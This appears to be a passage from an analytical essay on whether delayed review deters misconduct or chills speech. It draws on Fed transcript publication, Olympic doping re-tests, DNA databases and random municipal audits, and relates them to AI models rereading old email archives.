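Hansen and colleagues analysed the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan between 1987 and 2006, separating the economic discussion from the policy discussion. In the economic discussion, members described the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed what to do about interest rates and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

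Hansen and colleagues could simply count words, questions and numbers, but to measure content they used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each group, or topic, is a list of word probabilities, and each speech is a mixture of topics. Suppose a speech is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade, and the word "price" has a probability of 0.1 in the inflation topic and 0.02 in the trade topic. The expected share of "price" among the speech's words is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 7.6%. The algorithm starts with the actual words and estimates the topics and mixtures that fit them. Hansen and colleagues set it to find 40 topics.

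Some topics, such as regional business conditions, reveal little about what a member wants to do. To find the topics that reveal more, the researchers used data from Meade (2005), who had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker wanted a higher rate than Greenspan proposed, a lower one or the same. They used a regression to identify the topics that best predicted these positions and to estimate the probability that each member's remarks in the policy discussion contained no dissent.

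They then compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, using the 19 members serving at the time. Members spoke at greater length in the policy discussion but less often, asked 29% fewer questions, and cited about 50% more numbers. This looks like people reading out prepared statements, as Greenspan had warned Congress when he predicted "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Woolley and Gardner, in *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation*, similarly found fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript. Todd thinks even a casual reader will notice the more formal tone. The participant who wrote in Forbes doubted the effect was large.

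A before-and-after comparison can't establish that publication caused the change. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published an influential formula for setting interest rates, which may have made central bankers everywhere more technical. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page, staff also lightly edited speakers' words in the transcripts from 1994 onwards, which could have removed some short interjections.

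### Newer and longer-serving members

Hansen and colleagues' answer was to compare newer members with longer-serving ones in the same meetings, where everyone faced the same economy and the same editors. For each measure of speech, they estimated

speech = member's average + meeting's average + η × experience + φ × experience (after November 1993 only) + error

where experience is the number of years a member had worked in the Federal Reserve system. If reputation matters most to people who have yet to earn one, newcomers should react more strongly to publication, and φ captures that difference. The table gives it as the extra change for someone with 20 years less experience, relative to the average before publication. A dash means that the estimate wasn't statistically significant.

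| Measure | Average change, economic discussion | Extra change for newcomers | Average change, policy discussion | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (borderline) | – | +30% | – |
| Separate statements | – | – | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | – | – | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted chance of no dissent | not measured | not measured | – | +3.5% |

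In the economic discussion, newcomers also spent 24% more time on data than veterans, relative to the earlier average, and raised a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that they were preparing more. In the policy discussion, however, newcomers spoke less often, covered a narrower range of topics and were slightly less likely to dissent.

To test the method, Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, and found almost no significant differences between newcomers and veterans. However, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by an extra 47.5% after the false date, almost the same as after the real one, though the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. The other evidence of preparation is stronger, because the false date gave estimates in the opposite direction for time spent on data and for numbers in the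 policy discussion.

The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on participation. The 3.5% increase is small and was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics in their topic model instead of 40, though its size was similar. The falls in statements and questions don't depend on the topic model.

Members' remarks should become more informative with preparation and less informative with conformity. To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. A member counts as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later take up the same topics. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what the committee discussed at the next meeting rose by 1% to 6%, depending on how the similarity of two speeches was calculated, and their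 influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they don't claim that interest rate decisions improved. Even that conclusion depends on how they measured influence. A cautious newcomer who raised only topics everyone was about to discuss anyway would also look influential.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), which also uses the 1993 change, estimates that members' wish to look competent and unbiased did more good than their conformity did harm. However, it compares the committee with one whose members don't care about their reputations at all, and members already cared about theirs before 1993.

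### Dissent and pre-meetings

Meade and Stasavage had earlier tested for conformity more directly in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). Using Meade's hand-coded positions, they found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan once they knew about the transcripts. When Hansen and colleagues used the same measure to compare newcomers with veterans, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Their comparison would miss any caution that affected everyone equally, so it doesn't refute the original finding. But Hansen and colleagues' own measure of dissent didn't change on average either, so how much disagreement publication suppressed remains uncertain.

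Swank and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement moved to informal meetings. In their model, members who have to debate in public settle their differences informally first and then present a united front. They counted dissents by voting members in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 and the 32 from 1994 to 1997. Subtracting dissents by the governors, who work together in Washington, leaves those by the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks.

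| Dissents | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Regional presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors, in the vote | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Regional presidents, in the vote | 19 | 11 | −42% |

The larger fall among governors fits the theory, because they could easily talk before meetings and the presidents were left out of those conversations. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that Greenspan visited governors before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Later, the governors discussed policy with him at their own Monday meeting, which Meyer found a more genuine exchange than the prepared presentations the next day. Discussion also moves off the record in companies, although here the formal meeting still left a full transcript.

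Greenspan had predicted in 1993 that publication would lead to private talks of this sort. But Meyer joined three years after the disclosure, so his account doesn't show whether such talks were less common before it. The governors may also have dissented less because President Clinton had appointed new ones or because Greenspan had become more dominant. Easier decisions are a less likely explanation, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and only five times in the earlier one.

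Private talks among governors don't seem to explain the newcomers' behaviour. When Hansen and colleagues left out every governor except Greenspan, their main results became stronger.

The governors' unanimity lasted. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only four of the committee's 76 between 1994 and 2013, and argues that members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Members still disagree, and the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting differences in their beliefs about the economy, such as how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down.

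The Bank of England has tried to preserve preparation for meetings without encouraging conformity. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and mostly reads out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues like this arrangement because people reading from a script have already done their thinking. The reform followed a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. In an interview with Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Meade expected Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed as well.

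### How far the results apply to AI review

The officials could expect to be read by economists, journalists, politicians and perhaps future employers, and could guess that such people would respect a command of the data. Someone who writes an email today doesn't know what a model will be used to look for in ten years. They can't easily prepare for that review, but they can still say less, so AI review may produce less of the useful preparation and more of the harmful reticence.

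Publication was also nearly certain and came on a known schedule. In the deterrence formula, the chances that the record would survive and that somebody would read it were both close to 1. A vague expectation that AI might read old emails should have a weaker effect. However, few people have the patience to read thousands of pages of transcripts, and those who do could easily miss an awkward remark. A model would read every page and could compare what a member said in the meeting with emails from the day before.

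Most employees can keep their words off the record by phoning instead of writing, but committee members had to speak at recorded meetings as part of their job. The transcripts also cover lawful debate, so they provide evidence about chilling effects and effort but almost none about whether delayed review deters misconduct.

Hansen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation to rank committee members by their influence on other members. The officials couldn't have predicted this use of their words, because computer scientists published the method in 2003, ten years after the disclosure. The ranking drew partly on remarks from before November 1993, when most of those members thought nobody was keeping a transcript.

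## Athletes' samples and offenders' DNA kept for later tests

Olympic athletes also know that later methods may reveal misconduct that current ones miss. Laboratories test their urine and blood around the time of the Games, and the organisers then keep the samples for up to ten years in case chemists develop a better test. Police forces keep the DNA profiles of people who have faced criminal charges to compare with traces from later crimes. Re-tests of Olympic samples have caught many athletes but provide little evidence about whether storage deters doping. The evidence on deterrence from DNA databases is much stronger, although it concerns a shorter delay.

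### Storing samples for better tests

The International Olympic Committee has stored athletes' samples since the 2004 Athens Games, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. Samples can be stored without anyone knowing what later tests will look for, and proposals to store old versions of AI models are attractive for the same reason.

Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), both the agency (WADA) and the organisation that collected a sample can order new tests after a laboratory has reported the sample as negative. WADA can also take possession of any sample without warning, which makes it harder for a laboratory or sports body with something to hide to get rid of one.

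The re-tests use new methods but apply the rules that were in force when the sample was collected. The International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) describes a search for substances that were already banned in 2012. Athletes therefore don't risk punishment for something that was allowed when they did it. People who write emails have no such protection if a later reader judges them by newer standards. An athlete can also ask the laboratory to check a second container from the same collection, the B-sample, which reduces the risk of a false positive.

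The Code also obliges sports bodies to "vigorously pursue" every potential violation, and a body that repeatedly fails to do so can face proceedings itself. Sports bodies therefore have a reason to act on what a later review finds, which the company that finds the purchasing manager's old email may lack.

### What the re-tests found

The body breaks steroids down into substances called metabolites, which end up in the urine. Some disappear quickly, while others remain detectable for much longer. In 2012 an athlete could stop taking steroids early enough to pass the tests then in use. Chemists later learned to detect more of the long-term metabolites, and the same urine tested positive.

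The London programme covered 2,727 samples and found 73 violations, mostly with the new method. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is larger because disqualifying a gold medallist can move three other athletes up a place.

The German Sport University Cologne's *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012* lists 1,053 re-tested samples for Beijing, out of 4,800 tests at the Games, and 65 doping cases by August 2017. One round of re-tests produced provisional positives for 23 Beijing medallists, according to the Juneau Empire's *IOC: 45 more positive cases in retests*. The IOC reported that earlier re-tests of some of the stored samples, in 2009 for Beijing and 2015 for London, had led to sanctions against only six athletes.

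These figures amount to about 6% of the re-tested Beijing samples and 3% of the London ones, but they can't be used to estimate how common doping was. The International Testing Agency chose the London samples by risk, based on the sport, the country and any tips from investigators. It also couldn't detect drugs that still had no test.

Weightlifting had the most cases. In *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021) counted 61 weightlifters whose samples from the two Games later tested positive, 34 of them medallists. All but three of the 61 had taken one or both of the same two steroids. In one men's weight class in London, the re-tests caught eight lifters, including all three medallists. They also caught every weightlifter who had competed in London for Romania or Moldova.

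Positive tests in weightlifting have not always led to punishment. An independent investigation found that the International Weightlifting Federation had deliberately delayed telling 18 Azerbaijani athletes about their violations, which let them win medals in 2013. It also hadn't properly followed up positive tests from 21 Turkish lifters. In terms of the deterrence formula, the laboratory had read and understood the record, but the chance that anyone would act on it was low. The Olympic re-tests avoided this problem because the IOC controlled the samples.

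The federation eventually suspended nine national federations for a year because each had at least three violations from the re-tests, and it limited the teams that countries with many doping cases could send to the Tokyo Games. Punishing whole countries matters for deterrence because an athlete may have retired by the time a new test arrives, while the national federation still wants to send a team.

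### Whether storage deterred anyone

The International Testing Agency describes re-testing as "an additional layer of deterrence". In January 2026, after re-tests of samples from Rio had caught seven more athletes, it added that athletes who dope "should never feel safe" (International Testing Agency, 2026). It gave no data on whether they feel less safe or whether fewer athletes dope.

The number of athletes caught doesn't show whether storing samples deters doping, because it includes only those who weren't deterred. By the London Games the IOC had been storing samples for eight years, so athletes and their coaches could easily have known about it. Some athletes doped anyway. Others may have decided against it because they feared re-testing, but their clean samples look the same as those of athletes who never considered doping.

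The Rio re-tests produced ten positives, far fewer than London's 73 violations. Deterrence may not explain the difference, because laboratories probably already used some of the tests for long-term metabolites during the Rio Games, which would have left less for the re-tests to find. The number of samples re-tested may also have been different.

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues recommend storing samples from world and continental championships as well. If storage began at some championships before others, researchers could compare anonymous surveys of the athletes at each. This would test deterrence much better than another count of positive tests.

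The effect may also be modest. An athlete who wins in 2012 and loses the medal in 2019 has had seven years of fame and sponsorship, and a ban has little effect on a retired athlete. The International Testing Agency (2023) planned to first re-test the Rio athletes who were still competing, before the 2024 Paris Games. That order protects the next competition and reaches athletes while a ban can still affect their careers.

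### DNA databases in seven American states

A DNA database holds profiles of known people and profiles from crime scenes, and software looks for matches between them. It mainly helps the police when they have no suspect. Being in the database doesn't lengthen anyone's sentence, so if registered people commit fewer crimes, the likely reason is that they expect to get caught.

To measure the effect of registration, researchers have used the dates on which governments expanded their databases. Simply comparing registered offenders with others would be misleading, because the police tend to register people who have committed more serious crimes.

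Doleac (2016), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, studied database expansions in seven American states between 1994 and 2005. A man who left prison just after an expansion was much more likely to have to give a DNA sample than a similar man who left just before it. Courts had set release dates at sentencing, so prisoners couldn't choose whether to leave before or after an expansion. Doleac compared men released within a year of each expansion and adjusted for the new laws affecting only some of them.

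The requirement to give a sample reduced serious violent offenders' chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders, the reduction was 2.4 points, or 6%, and only borderline significant. It shrank to 1.2 points when Doleac accounted for the month of release.

These numbers combine two opposing effects. A database may deter people from committing crimes, but it also helps the police convict those who do. Suppose 40% of released prisoners would reoffend and half of those would be convicted, so that 20% would have a new conviction. If registration cut reoffending to 30% but raised reoffenders' chance of conviction to 60%, 18% would have one. Convictions would fall by only a tenth, although reoffending fell by a quarter. Doleac's estimates are therefore lower bounds on deterrence.

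In an earlier draft, however, Doleac (2012) reported the opposite, that violent offenders in the database were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders outside it. Doleac attributed this to better detection outweighing deterrence. The net effect is weak evidence by itself because its sign changed between drafts.

Doleac also found that crime fell more where databases grew faster. Growth in the average state database between 2000 and 2010 reduced violent crime by an estimated 7% to 45%. On these estimates, preventing one serious crime costs less than $600 with DNA profiles, about $7,600 with longer sentences and at least $26,300 with more police. This fits Becker's point that technology can make it cheap to achieve a high chance of conviction.

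### Denmark's 2005 reform

*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) separates the databases' effect on deterrence from their effect on detection. Until May 2005, the Danish police could register a suspect's DNA profile only if the crime was one of a few very serious kinds and the profile was essential to the investigation. A new law then let them register anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Over the summer many officers were on holiday and the police lacked sampling kits, but by October the share of charged people who were registered had risen from 4% to almost 40%.

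The study covers 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 who were charged in the two years before that summer or the two years after it. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk of reoffending, so the date of the charge worked much like a lottery. The law raised the chance of registration by only about 35 percentage points, so Anker and colleagues divided the difference between the groups by 0.35 to estimate the effect on those registered because of the law. For example, if reconvictions fell by 2.3 points across everyone charged, the effect on those men would be 2.3 / 0.35, or about 6.5 points.

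That is roughly what happened in the first year. Registration reduced the chance of a new conviction by 6.5 percentage points from 15.3%, a fall of 42%. After three years the reduction was 4.7 points and only borderline significant, although the fall in the number of convictions was clearer. The researchers also ran the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years, and found no significant effect.

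The researchers used the delay in laboratory results to separate deterrence from better detection. The Danish police usually waited up to four weeks for a DNA result, so if they charged someone within three weeks of a crime, a database match almost certainly hadn't led them to the suspect. A fall in these quick cases must therefore come from deterrence, while the slower cases reflect both effects.

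Write Δ for the change in the number of crimes per person, c for the share of crimes that the police solve without the database, q for the share of solved crimes with a quick charge, and δ for the extra crimes that the database helps to solve. Then

change in quick cases = q × c × Δ

change in slow cases = (1 − q) × c × Δ + δ

Over three years, c was about 0.40 and q about 0.62, so the police solved roughly a quarter of all crimes quickly. Quick cases fell by about 0.13 per person, which implies crimes fell by 0.13 / 0.25, or about 0.52 per person. Deterrence alone should have reduced slow cases by about 0.08 per person. But slow cases hardly changed, so the database must have helped the police solve about 0.08 more crimes per person.

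Without registration, each man would have committed an estimated 1.63 crimes over the three years, so the fall of 0.52 is a drop of about 32%. The extra 0.08 solved crimes are just under 5% of 1.63, which raises the share of crimes solved by about 12% of its original level. Dividing 32 by 12 gives the main result: a 1% increase in the chance of getting caught reduces crime by about 2.7%.

This calculation assumes that registration deters the two kinds of crime equally. If the effects differed by 20%, the result would be between 2.4% and 2.9%. The men's beliefs are a bigger source of uncertainty. Those who had watched a lot of crime dramas may have overestimated what DNA testing can do, and so responded to a larger increase in risk than the real one.

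### Why the Danish evidence matters for delayed review

Most evidence on deterrence mixes several changes together. More police, for example, may prevent crime by being present as well as by making arrests more likely. The Danish reform changed little except the chance that a trace left at a crime scene would identify the person who left it. The men knew about the change because each had given a sample, and the researchers measured how they behaved afterwards instead of asking what they would do. The study is therefore some of the closest available evidence for the claim that people misbehave less when they know a machine can read what they leave behind.

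The study doesn't show that a ten-year delay would work equally well, because the offender's profile was usually in the database before the crime, and a match could follow within weeks. Convictions for crimes that the men had committed before registration didn't rise, so the measured effect came from crimes they decided not to commit after registration.

Emails are also much harder to interpret than DNA. A good DNA match leaves very little doubt about whose DNA it is, although the police still have to establish how it got there. A message about a free holiday could be about a bribe, a joke or a legitimate prize, so false positives are more likely. In *DNA Databases Deter Crime*, Doleac compares a profile to a Social Security number and says it contains no sensitive genetic information, whereas an email archive can reveal an employee's opinions, illnesses and complaints about their boss. DNA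 databases therefore provide no evidence about chilling effects on speech.

It is also easier to avoid leaving emails than DNA, because the purchasing manager can phone instead. Anker and colleagues point out that people shed skin cells constantly and that removing DNA from a crime scene could mean bleaching it. Matches rose sharply after the reform, so offenders evidently hadn't learned to avoid leaving traces.

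It is also unclear how far the results apply to office workers. The Danish study covers young men who had already been charged with a crime, and Anker and colleagues warn against applying it to the whole population. Registration had no statistically significant effect on the older men in the sample, aged 24 to 30. But it reduced reconvictions by 71% among men facing their first charge, compared with 30% among the others. People with more to lose may respond more strongly, which would suggest a larger effect on a manager with a career and a mortgage.

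### Limitation periods

A limitation period is a deadline after which nobody can bring a case. Such deadlines exist partly because evidence gets worse with time, as witnesses forget and documents disappear. They also push authorities to act promptly, and they let people get on with their lives, which is also one aim of the proposals to give old records less weight.

Better storage only partly removes the first reason. A frozen sample may last, though the International Testing Agency had to consider whether the London samples were still in good condition. The athlete's own evidence is less likely to survive. WADA's rules can spare athletes a ban if the drug came from a contaminated source, but someone who learns of a positive test nine years later probably no longer has the bottle of supplements. Similarly, an engineer accused over an old email may have lost the notes that explained it.

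Anti-doping authorities now have ten years to notify an athlete of an alleged violation, or at least make a reasonable attempt to. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 16 Statute of Limitations*, part of New Zealand's rules, follows the World Anti-Doping Code in setting this limit. The limit for the London samples was eight years, so the programme had to stop re-testing them in 2020. Re-testing therefore cannot catch an athlete who took a substance in 2012 that chemists learned to detect only in 2021.

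The deadline applies to the notice, so the case can finish later. The Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov finished 15th in Rio. He gave a sample on 12 August 2016, and a tribunal disqualified his Rio results on 18 September 2026, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

*Prosecuting historic doping*, an article on extending the time limit from eight years to ten, predicted that the longer limit would discourage current athletes from doping. How much deterrence the extension adds depends on how fast tests improve. Suppose that chemists have a fixed chance each year of developing a test for a particular drug, and that athletes, like the purchasing manager, discount a later penalty by a factor of 0.9 a year. The last column of the table compares the deterrent under a ten-year limit with that under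 no limit.

| Chance of a new test each year | Test arrives within 8 years | Test arrives within 10 years | Share of the deterrent that remains under a ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 26% | 74% |
| 10% | 57% | 65% | 88% |

With these invented numbers, a ten-year limit keeps most of the deterrent, because people who discount the future care little about a penalty in year fifteen. The limit matters more when tests improve slowly or when people worry a great deal about their reputation late in life. It would matter most to someone who could predict the technology, because an athlete who was sure that no test would arrive for eleven years could ignore the stored sample.

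Limitation periods also apply only to formal cases. If a regulator had ten years to act on the purchasing manager's email and a model found it after fifteen, the regulator could no longer impose a fine. But a journalist could still publish the email, and a new employer could withdraw a job offer because of it. No deadline protects someone who wrote a lawful but embarrassing message, because there was never a case to bring.

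## Random audits of local governments

Local officials who spend public money are more like the purchasing manager than the men in the Danish DNA study, who had already faced criminal charges, because the officials have careers to protect and most of their work is documented. Researchers have measured whether such officials in Indonesia, Brazil and Puerto Rico stole less when they knew that auditors would or might check their spending afterwards.

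### Village roads in Indonesia

In late 2003 on Java, 608 villages were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had a grant of about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, picked subdistricts at random and arranged for 283 villages in them to be told, before construction began, that they would certainly be audited. The auditors would inspect the road and the accounts, then read out their findings at an open village meeting.

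Villages had to account for every rupiah, so stolen money appeared in the accounts as materials or labour that the project never received. After construction, engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so Olken also built four short test roads from known quantities to measure normal losses. He calculated missing spending as the logarithm of the reported cost minus the logarithm of the estimated cost, which is roughly the share missing. A village that reported $8,800 for a road worth $7,000 would score about 23%.

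Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages without the announcement and 19.2% in villages with it, or about 30% lower. The result is only borderline statistically significant, and in one version of the analysis the difference was 4.8 percentage points and not significant. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other small works, the difference was about nine percentage points in every version.

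The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Some villages had already been audited once during construction, but their results were no better than those of villages still waiting for a first audit. The expectation of an audit, rather than anything the auditors did on arrival, therefore seems to have reduced the theft. The villagers didn't know that engineers would dig up the road, so they had no reason to prepare for it.

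About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The chance that someone would read the record was 1, but the later steps in the deterrence formula were weak. Auditors found at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more money missing, but a missing receipt doesn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they mainly risked public embarrassment, having to return the money and losing votes. Village heads who faced an election within two years responded most, and Olken estimates that missing spending in their audited villages fell to about 6%.

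Olken also tried to get villagers to check the spending themselves. In some villages, the researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others they added anonymous comment forms. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to care about, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that these measures reduced missing spending considerably in villages that expected no audit, but had no effect in villages that expected one. The purchasing manager's colleagues might similarly stop asking about odd quotes if they thought a model would catch them.

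### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery, usually 60 at a time. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors took a week or two to check how each municipality had used federal money over the previous three or four years. The office published the reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the police and local legislators. By the time of an audit, the mayor could no longer change most of the spending under review. The chance of an audit during a mayor's four-year term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

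The audit lotteries selected some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared these municipalities with those selected for the first time in the same lotteries, between 2006 and 2013. Auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts, such as payments to firms that existed only on paper, in the municipalities with a past audit. Mismanagement, such as badly completed documents, differed little between the two groups.

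It isn't obvious why a past audit should matter, since both groups faced the same chance of being drawn in these lotteries. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors didn't know how large the risk was, because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, and that they learned from experience. In their model, a mayor's new estimate of the risk is

(b₀ + y) / (b₀ + b₁ + n)

where n is the number of municipalities whose luck the mayor observes in one term, y is the number of those that had an audit, b₀ / (b₀ + b₁) is the mayor's earlier estimate, and b₀ + b₁ measures how firmly the mayor held it. Avis and colleagues set this last number at 20. If a mayor started with an estimate of 20%, b₀ would be 4, and an audit at home would raise the estimate to 5/21, or 24%. If the mayor also heard that two of five neighbouring municipalities had been drawn, it would rise to 7/26, or 27%. If none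 of the six had been, it would fall to 15%.

The effect on neighbours fits this explanation. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station, but had no apparent effect in those without local media. In 2010 a radio station announced the arrest of a mayor whose thefts the auditors had uncovered. According to a political blog, the mayor of a neighbouring town was then seen leaving in a small plane.

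Audits could reduce corruption because voters remove corrupt mayors, because mayors worry about the next election, or because mayors fear prosecution and disgrace. Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction to this last reason, which they call "legal costs". A past audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by 20%. There was no clear difference in response between first-term mayors and second-term mayors, who couldn't run again, but that comparison is imprecise, so the 72% depends heavily on the model. The fear of losing votes seems to have mattered more in Java, where prosecution was unlikely.

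### A warning one year ahead

Past audits change what mayors believe about the risk of an audit, but the comptroller's office also ran an experiment that changed the risk itself. In May 2009 it publicly drew 120 municipalities and informed their mayors by letter that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This made their risk for that year 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) compares the 30 with 90 municipalities audited at about the same time without a warning.

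Auditors found evidence of corruption in about 32% of purchases in the municipalities without a warning, and the share was about 15 percentage points lower in those with one. Most of the difference came from purchases in which officials could limit who bid, for example by inviting only certain firms. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases also fell by about 10 percentage points, from 18%. This estimate of the fall is less reliable because the auditors often gave no amount, in which case the researchers counted all the money covered by the inspection. Without this step, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

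The warning had no detectable effect on health workers. About half of households said that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month, and the share was the same where an audit was more likely. Zamboni and Litschig point out that a health worker accused of absence can deny it and risks only losing their job. Procurement officials, by contrast, have to document every step of a purchase and can go to prison for fraud. This duty also makes it harder to move dealings off the record, since an official can agree on a bribe by phone but still has to produce the bids.

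There was no clear effect on fraud in a cash benefit for poor families either, but there was little fraud to deter. Neighbours and local administrators can easily see how many children a family has, so cheating is risky even without an audit.

| Place | Chance of an audit | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 4% to 100% | Missing road spending | 27.7% to 19.2% |
| Brazil, warning | About 5% to 25% | Purchases with evidence of corruption | About 32% to 17% |
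| Brazil, past audit | Same for both groups | Corrupt acts found | 7.9% fewer |

The warning in Brazil raised the risk of an audit by much less than the announcement in Java but had a larger proportional effect. One likely reason is that the penalties in Brazil were harsher and prosecutors could use the paperwork as evidence. Another is that researchers measured corruption in Brazil from the auditors' own findings, without an independent physical check such as digging up roads, so officials who became better at hiding corruption would look more honest. Zamboni and Litschig doubt that this explains the whole effect, because violations that are hard to hide, such as using a procedure that restricts competition too much, also became less common.

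The results for ordinary officials are less encouraging. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied Brazilian bureaucrats after audits and found only one short-run improvement, in management practices, which lasted four years and occurred only in very corrupt municipalities. Timing may explain some of the difference. The 2009 letter warned of a future audit, whereas a municipality that had just been audited couldn't be drawn again for several lotteries.

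### Audits before elections in Puerto Rico

Mayors in Puerto Rico could better predict when they would be audited. The government has audited municipalities routinely since the 1950s and given the findings to the press (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). Some reports came out shortly before an election and others shortly after, too late for voters to use.

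*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found much less corruption in municipalities audited before the election. Zamboni and Litschig put the reduction at about 67%. By the next audit, however, these municipalities were no less corrupt than the others, even though their mayors had been more likely to win re-election.

Voters can't see what a mayor does and have to judge from the results. A mayor who would like to steal therefore has a strong reason to behave well before a well-timed audit, because a good report helps the mayor win re-election. An earlier draft, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2011), used a model to show that a mayor whose reputation has just improved is likely to steal more in the next term. The audits thus helped voters choose politicians who respond to incentives,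 but not necessarily honest ones.

A known review date gives people a reason to behave only until that date. If the purchasing manager's company read emails only in the year before it decided on promotions, the manager could accept the holiday a year later, when nobody was reading the emails. Brazil's audit lottery gave mayors no such safe period, except just after an audit. An archive that a model can reread at any time would leave them no safe period, as long as the records survive and someone still has a reason to act on them.

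Neighbouring municipalities also reacted differently in Puerto Rico than in Brazil, where a neighbour's audit reduced corruption. *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023) estimates that reported corruption by Puerto Rican mayors and vice mayors was 51% higher where two-thirds of the adjacent municipalities had a well-timed audit. One possible reason for the difference is that a Brazilian mayor could learn from a neighbour's audit that audits were more common than expected, while a Puerto Rican mayor already knew the schedule.

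### Substitution into unaudited misconduct

Officials who expect an audit may also cheat in ways the auditors don't check. The auditors in Java looked at accounts and roads but not at who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Among all households, 30% did such work.

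Olken considered a more innocent explanation, that officials facing an audit wanted workers they could trust. But people with many social ties, who should be trustworthy for similar reasons, got no significant increase in work. Relatives were also more likely than similar people to get the better-paid jobs. This evidence suggests nepotism but doesn't prove it. If it was nepotism, the villages still gained something, because their roads contained more gravel.

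Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits in Chile led officials to use fewer auctions. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on a purchase by auction as on a comparable direct contract, and found twice as many violations. Fewer suppliers competed, and firms that already had the business became more likely to win. Officials with no interest in bribes could also avoid auctions, because auctions have more rules to break by accident. That would be closer to a chilling effect than to substitution by wrongdoers.

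The warning in Brazil had roughly the opposite effect, as officials made fewer purchases with restricted bidding. Brazilian auditors treated an unnecessarily restrictive procedure as a violation in itself, so officials were safer choosing a more competitive one. How an audit affects honest officials therefore depends a good deal on what the auditors check.

Avis and colleagues found that past audits in Brazil didn't shift corruption between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, or move municipal spending into areas where theft was less common. Mayors would have found it hard to plan such a shift, because the programmes under audit changed from lottery to lottery. But the auditors checked only certain federal funds. Zamboni and Litschig found no unusual changes in municipal budgets during the year of higher audit risk or the year after, but they couldn't rule out that officials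 stole from other funds or waited until the risk had fallen.

Machine reading could close some of these gaps, because a model can read all of a municipality's files, including hiring records as well as road accounts. But it can't detect what isn't in the files, such as a health worker's absence that nobody wrote down.

### Audits that use AI

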